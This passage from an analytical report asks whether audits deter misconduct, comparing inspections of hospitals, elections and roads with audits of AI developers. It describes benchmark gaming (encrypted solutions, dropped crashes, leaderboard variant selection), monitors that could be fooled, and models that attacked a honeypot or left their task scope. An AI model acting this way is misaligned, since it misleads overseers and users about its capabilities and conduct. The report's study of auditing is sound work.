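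Making inspections unannounced doesn't necessarily solve this problem. American hospitals receive unannounced accreditation visits, which typically last about a week. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared older patients admitted during these visits with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Of those admitted during a visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the rates were 5.93% and 6.41%.

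The effect was small, and the overall result was only narrowly statistically significant. If the effect is real, hospital staff did more than tidy their paperwork, because they can't easily fake a patient's survival. They gave slightly better care for a week and then went back to normal. The inspections were unannounced, but staff knew about them as soon as they began.

### Displaced fraud in Ghana

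Misconduct can also move elsewhere. *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (Ichino and Schündeln, 2012) reports an experiment conducted before Ghana's 2008 election, in which observers watched for irregularities in voter registration, such as parties bringing in people who weren't entitled to register. The researchers randomly chose which constituencies would have observers, and then which areas within those constituencies the observers would visit.

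Within the constituencies that had observers, the number of registered voters grew about one-sixth less in the areas observers visited than in those they didn't. Some of the missing registrations seem to have been made in nearby areas instead. Comparing visited and unvisited areas therefore overstates deterrence, because each displaced registration lowers the count in one and raises it in the other. The researchers could detect this only because they also had constituencies without observers for comparison. Registrations grew less in constituencies with observers than in those without, so the observers probably deterred some irregularities and displaced others.

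### Why some inspections work better

| Setting | What people knew beforehand | What escaped inspection | Measure of conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads in Indonesia | An audit was certain | Who got jobs | Engineers' samples | Less money missing, more jobs for relatives |
| Spending in Brazil | An audit was possible | Projects the auditors didn't draw | Later audits | 7.9% fewer corrupt acts |
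| Air in the US | The exact days | All other days | Satellites | Cleaner air on monitored days |
| Volkswagen | The exact test | Normal driving | Equipment on the road | Clean in the laboratory only |
| Hand washing | Where the auditor was | Places out of sight | Electronic dispensers | About three times as much washing in view |
| Hospital visits | Nothing until the visit began | All other weeks | Patient deaths | Slightly fewer deaths during visits |
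| Registration in Ghana | Which areas had observers | Nearby areas | Numbers registered | Partly deterred, partly displaced |

Whether people can behave well just for the inspection seems to matter more than whether they know it is coming. The Indonesian villages knew for certain that an audit was coming and stole less, while the hospitals had no warning and improved only for a week. A nurse can easily wash their hands while an auditor is watching, but a village can't add gravel to its road for the day of the audit and remove it afterwards. Inspections work better when they examine something that lasts, such as a road or a set of accounts, because the evidence also covers the time when nobody was looking.

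Coverage matters for a similar reason. In most of these cases, people could tell what the inspectors would leave out, and misconduct continued or appeared there. Brazil's mayors were less able to predict this, because the lottery chose the municipality and the agency then randomly selected which of its projects to inspect.

Higher stakes can make people more honest or better at evasion. Audits of road projects in Indonesian villages worked best where an election was coming up. In the United States, the difference in air pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was greatest in counties close to the legal limit. The villages couldn't easily hide a road that was too thin, but the counties knew which days would not be monitored. Raising penalties without closing such gaps in monitoring may therefore lead to more evasion.

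Most of the official records looked better than the reality, and only separate measurements, such as the backchecks in Gujarat, revealed the difference. Researchers tend to look for such measurements where they already suspect a problem, so these cases don't show how often inspections fail in general.

### Larch compared with a village

If Larch's logs of past test runs are complete and nobody can edit them later, an auditor who picks runs at random will see how Larch behaved before it knew which runs would be checked. Testing a model in an agreed week before its release is more like the Volkswagen laboratory test, because both the developer and the model may recognise that it is a test.

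The problem of coverage applies here too. The November agreements with OpenAI specify what each assessment covers, and METR's covers one training run. OpenAI therefore knows which of its runs METR won't examine, although nothing suggests that it has misused that knowledge. If Larch knew that auditors would check only its coding benchmark, it could handle that benchmark scrupulously and drop inconvenient crashes from its customer service results.

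Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Brazil could run a lottery because it had thousands of municipalities, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Choosing one company at random each year would leave most unexamined, so it makes more sense to examine them all and randomly select which runs to audit. The villages and municipalities also couldn't refuse an audit, whereas most evaluators of AI companies still need the company's invitation.

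Larch also faces milder consequences than a Brazilian mayor, who could be arrested or barred from office. If Larch inflates a coding score, it mostly risks embarrassment, and it may have replaced the model by the time an auditor reports. L may therefore be small compared with the sales from a successful launch. Gaming is also harder to prove than a shortage of gravel, because Larch can often describe a favourable choice of settings as legitimate tuning.

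The Indonesian audits also only had to deter people, while an audit of Larch may need to change a model's behaviour as well. It can do that only through Larch's response to the audit.

Measuring deterrence in AI would require something like the satellite data. For ordinary benchmarks, outsiders could write new questions of the same kind after a model's release, run them through the public interface, and measure how far the developer's published score exceeds the new one. This gap would partly reflect harmless differences in settings, but these should be similar across benchmarks. An independent body could choose half of the benchmarks at random and announce in advance that it would audit the developers' runs on them. A smaller gap on those benchmarks would be evidence of deterrence that didn't depend on what the auditors caught.

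The experiment would have the same problem as the one in Ghana, because developers could move their gaming to the other half. The organisers would also need to compare the results with a period, or a group of developers, without any audits. The public interface wouldn't be enough for dangerous abilities, so the people measuring deterrence would need much the same access as the auditors, and the developer would know they were there.

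## Do published findings change what developers do?

Nobody has run an experiment like that on AI developers. The evidence so far consists of cases in which outsiders reported a problem and a company or benchmark maintainer later changed something. Such a case is convincing if the change followed a dated finding, something specific connects the two, and companies the report didn't cover did not make the same change.

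Suppose an auditor reports in March that a developer called Larch left six crashed tasks out of its coding score, and in June Larch begins counting crashes as failures. If Larch had already approved the new rule in February, the report didn't cause the change. If every other developer also adopted the rule in June, they were probably all responding to something else, such as a new benchmark requirement.

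The kind of change Larch makes also matters. Correcting the published score repairs one fault, while a new policy on crashes affects future scores too. Neither shows that Larch games its tests less in general, including on benchmarks no auditor has looked at.

### Facial analysis after Gender Shades

The best comparison comes from an older and simpler kind of AI. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that guessed whether a photographed face belonged to a man or a woman. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii in May 2017, and all three had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women.

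Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered. In the table, the "gap" is the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
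| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5 |

All three companies named in the Gender Shades audit released new versions within about seven months of receiving the findings, and their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that it influenced them.

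Two problems weaken the comparison with Amazon and Kairos. Nobody had tested those companies in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. They also weren't chosen at random. The researchers included Kairos because it had engaged publicly with Gender Shades, so it had presumably felt some pressure from the audit even though the audit didn't name it.

The 2018 results also show that a company's choice of settings can make a fix look much better than it is. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software assigned more than 99% confidence.

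Developers can also respond to a narrow audit by fixing only what it tested. The retest used the same task and photographs, although the researchers had not given the photographs to any company in the meantime. A later NIST study tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn in *Saving Face* that auditors of facial recognition must take care not to add to the harm they are measuring. IBM, for example, responded to the criticism by building a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs, without giving the people in them a chance to consent.

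### Terminal-Bench's new rules

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark whose rules affect how developers run their tests. After people found several kinds of cheating on the 2.0 leaderboard, its maintainers announced that submitters must provide a transcript for every passing attempt. An AI judge reads these transcripts. If a model exploited a loophole, for instance by downloading a solution, that attempt scores zero, though the submitter can challenge the decision. If the submitter altered the benchmark or gave its agent information about particular tasks, the maintainers remove the whole submission.

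The maintainers give the cheating as their reason for the rules, but it is unclear whose findings prompted them. The announcement is undated and credits the community in general. It covers Pilot and ForgeCode, the two coding agents in the audit by Stein and colleagues, but doesn't mention that audit. The audit may have led to the rules, or the maintainers may have learned about the same cases from someone else.

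The maintainers also took Pilot off the leaderboard and invited its developer, QuantFlow, to resubmit. QuantFlow said it had uploaded the test files by accident. The maintainers rescored ForgeCode's affected attempts as zero.

The case of the third company, OpenBlock, suggests that a correction may not mean a developer has stopped cheating. OpenBlock changed the time limits in its original Terminal-Bench 1.0 submission, said it hadn't known this was cheating, and resubmitted. The maintainers also report that they removed OpenBlock's agent from the leaderboard because it contained encrypted solutions, and that OpenBlock apologised publicly. The order of the announcement suggests that the encrypted solutions came after the time limit changes, in which case OpenBlock went from a visible violation to a hidden one.

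In the earlier model of deterrence, the rules raise both the chance of an inspection and the penalty for getting caught, but they leave gaps. A submitter could run the benchmark ten times and send in only the best run, since nobody would see the other transcripts. The maintainers also plan to publish their judge so that submitters can find mistakes before uploading, but a dishonest submitter could keep adjusting its agent until the judge no longer flagged its runs.

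### What Chatbot Arena changed

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh and colleagues asked Chatbot Arena to limit private variants and publish every score. LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, accepted some of their other recommendations but neither of these. The table compares LMArena's reply with two later versions of its policy, the second published after it had shortened its name to Arena.

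| Issue | Reply to the paper | September 2025 policy | April 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private variants | Every developer may test several | Same, with no fixed limit | Same |
| Scores based on votes before release | "Provisional" until 2,000 new votes, if over 10 models were tested in parallel | "Preliminary" until there are enough new votes, however many were tested | Same |
| Models withdrawn from voting | Will mark them clearly | Public list | Public list |
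| How often a model appears | Best models appear more often | More often if its score is high or uncertain | Usually equal, with adjustments |
| Does the tested model match the released one? | – | – | Developer must confirm this in writing if the model debuts on the site |

The list of withdrawn models and the label for early scores meet most of the test's conditions. Both came after the paper, and LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* presents them as responses to the paper's recommendations. The list also addresses the paper's specific finding that 205 of 243 public models had been withdrawn without notice. The changes in Arena's April 2026 policy are harder to attribute to the paper. They address problems it raised, but they came a year later, and the policy credits community feedback only in general terms.

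In its reply, LMArena mostly defended its existing practice on private variants. It said that any developer could test as many variants as it liked, subject to capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. It also objected that the claimed gain of 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of noise. That objection seems fair. LMArena said that two identical copies of a model had received different scores only because of ordinary statistical noise, but this doesn't answer Singh and colleagues' criticism, because a developer that tests many variants benefits from that noise.

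In an earlier reply on social media, LMArena had also said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the reply did not address the paper's point that a company can wait for the scores and then release the variant that did best.

New votes reduce the resulting bias. If a score's margin of error is ±20 points, its standard error is about 10, and the best of ten equally good variants will score about 15 points too high on average. If that score comes from 2,000 votes and Arena adds 2,000 more, weighting all votes equally, the bias falls by half, to about 8 points. With 10,000 new votes, it falls to under 3. LMArena's own estimate is similar, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If Arena discarded the votes it had collected before release, the bias would disappear immediately.

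The label therefore makes the published scores more reliable, but doesn't show that companies test fewer variants or choose among them differently. Cohere explains that the researchers counted each company's private variants from random samples of the site between January and March 2025. Outsiders could repeat the count with the same method to see whether the numbers have changed.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

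Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and could retrain the model to be more dangerous. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI therefore trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested whether that version reached the "High" level of danger in the company's safety framework.

OpenAI asked outside groups to review its retraining work instead of repeating it, because the retraining was expensive. It showed them records of its own evaluation runs over several weeks. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI says the reviewers' feedback changed the final retraining process. Its model card, which describes the model and its tests, lists the adopted and rejected recommendations separately, and OpenAI gave reasons for each rejection.

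This is strong evidence that outside advice changed a test, because OpenAI itself credits the reviewers. Outsiders can also see which advice OpenAI rejected, which is unusual. But nine out of 17 makes OpenAI look more receptive than it may have been, because it had limited what METR could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, either improve the search for dangerous abilities or add tests, and be possible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR couldn't use the review to ask for a six-month study or a delay to the release.

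The changes made the test stricter, and OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach the "High" level. Readers can't tell from the number of accepted recommendations whether the eight that OpenAI declined could have changed that conclusion.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's most drastic response to the Hugging Face attack came before Wijk and colleagues published their outside report on 26 August, so publication can't have caused it. By 20 August, OpenAI had slowed some frontier training to strengthen security and monitoring, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

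The investigators had been visiting OpenAI since late July, so their private conversations with the company may have contributed. But OpenAI was also investigating the matter itself, and Hugging Face had already made the attack public. OpenAI would probably have had to act even if no outsider had read a transcript.

OpenAI's agreements with four embedded evaluators came in November, well after the report, and other events by then make it less likely that the report was the main reason for them. OpenAI had signed the White House Accord, which calls for independent reviews. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Anthropic, which the investigators hadn't examined, had also pledged to accept embedded evaluators before OpenAI did.

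There is also some evidence that the models' behaviour improved. GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the honeypot in the test that OpenAI built after the incident, and Astra never did. But OpenAI may have learned more from its own review of past training than from the outside report, which couldn't cover training. The wider problem also remained. According to ITPro, OpenAI later decided not to release its next Astra model because the model hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks.

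In a separate pilot that summer, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to CNA, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

### No change, or a reversal

Cases where findings led to changes are easier to find than cases where they didn't, because companies announce improvements but rarely announce that they ignored a report. METR's Frontier Risk Report found that monitoring at the four companies it covered varied in quality and could be fooled. METR's progress report to its supporters, a natural place to mention improvements, doesn't name any change the companies made in response. However, it covers only about six weeks after the Frontier Risk Report was published, so changes may have come later.

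The effect of published criticism can also fade. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Much of that gain came from information that companies published during the scoring process, a fairly direct effect of being scored. The average fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition.

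The fall is partly due to changes the researchers made in 2025, when they revised their questions and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. Even so, it doesn't support the idea that repeated public scoring steadily pushes companies to disclose more. The index also measures disclosure rather than accuracy, so Larch could gain points by describing how it runs its coding benchmark without letting anyone check the description.

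### Repairs, policies and gaming

| Change | Did the finding come first? | What connects them? | What did others do? | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better facial analysis | Yes | Two companies cited the audit | Had larger gaps, but no earlier figures | Repair |
| Terminal-Bench's rules | Cheating yes, Stein audit unclear | Maintainers cite the cheating | Not compared | Policy |
| Arena's labels and list | Yes | LMArena's reply | Not compared | Policy |
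| Stricter gpt-oss tests | Yes | OpenAI credits the reviewers | Not compared | Repair |
| OpenAI's training pause | Not the public report | Same incident | Not compared | Temporary policy |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Yes | Timing, but other pressures too | Anthropic pledged first | Policy |
| OpenAI's monitoring fixes | Yes | OpenAI's statement | Not compared | Unverified repair |

None of these cases includes an independent measure of how much developers gamed their tests before and after. The policies at Terminal-Bench and Arena are the most relevant, but they directly change only what the benchmarks accept. A developer might respond by running cleaner tests, hiding its shortcuts better or promoting its scores on a benchmark with looser rules.

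Once somebody had pointed out the faults in their systems, IBM and OpenAI had their own reasons to fix them. IBM didn't profit from misclassifying women, and OpenAI doesn't want holes in its monitoring. Larch's inflated score, however, helps it sell the model. Evidence that developers repair faults is therefore only weak evidence that they would give up a profitable form of gaming.

### Private warnings and public reports

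Reporting findings privately seems to work well for faults that a company wants to fix. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities and a way to exploit them that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits such collaborations with improving security. Publishing the details before the vulnerabilities were fixed would have helped attackers, and CAISI could check the fix by trying the same attack again.

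It is hard to know how often private warnings work, because companies mostly decide which ones the public hears about. If OpenAI fixed half of the problems outsiders reported and described only those, its record would look perfect. The gpt-oss review is more informative than most because both METR and OpenAI disclosed the refusals.

If an auditor privately tells Larch that gaming inflated its 71% score, Larch loses almost nothing by leaving the score online until its next model comes out. A public report lets customers discount the score and rivals complain about it. Raji and Buolamwini also think it helped that Gender Shades named several companies at once, because each had to worry that the others would improve first. That effect is plausible, but their study can't separate it from the embarrassment of being named.

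Gender Shades combined a private warning with public naming, much as security researchers do when they report software flaws. The researchers sent the companies the paper, with company names removed, on 19 December 2017, and published the findings with the names in February 2018. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the paper, about two weeks after the press had named the company. Two weeks is very little time to rebuild a product, so IBM had probably started work after the private warning. But it also knew that publication was coming, so its speed isn't evidence that a private warning alone would have been enough.

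An auditor could treat Larch the same way, by reporting the six dropped crashes privately and publishing after 60 days with or without a correction. This would be easy if the evidence came from public transcripts. Embedded evaluators have less freedom, because the developer may be able to redact the details they would need to publish. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, for example, passing a deadline would not entitle Transluce to publish a finding about a model that OpenAI uses only internally.
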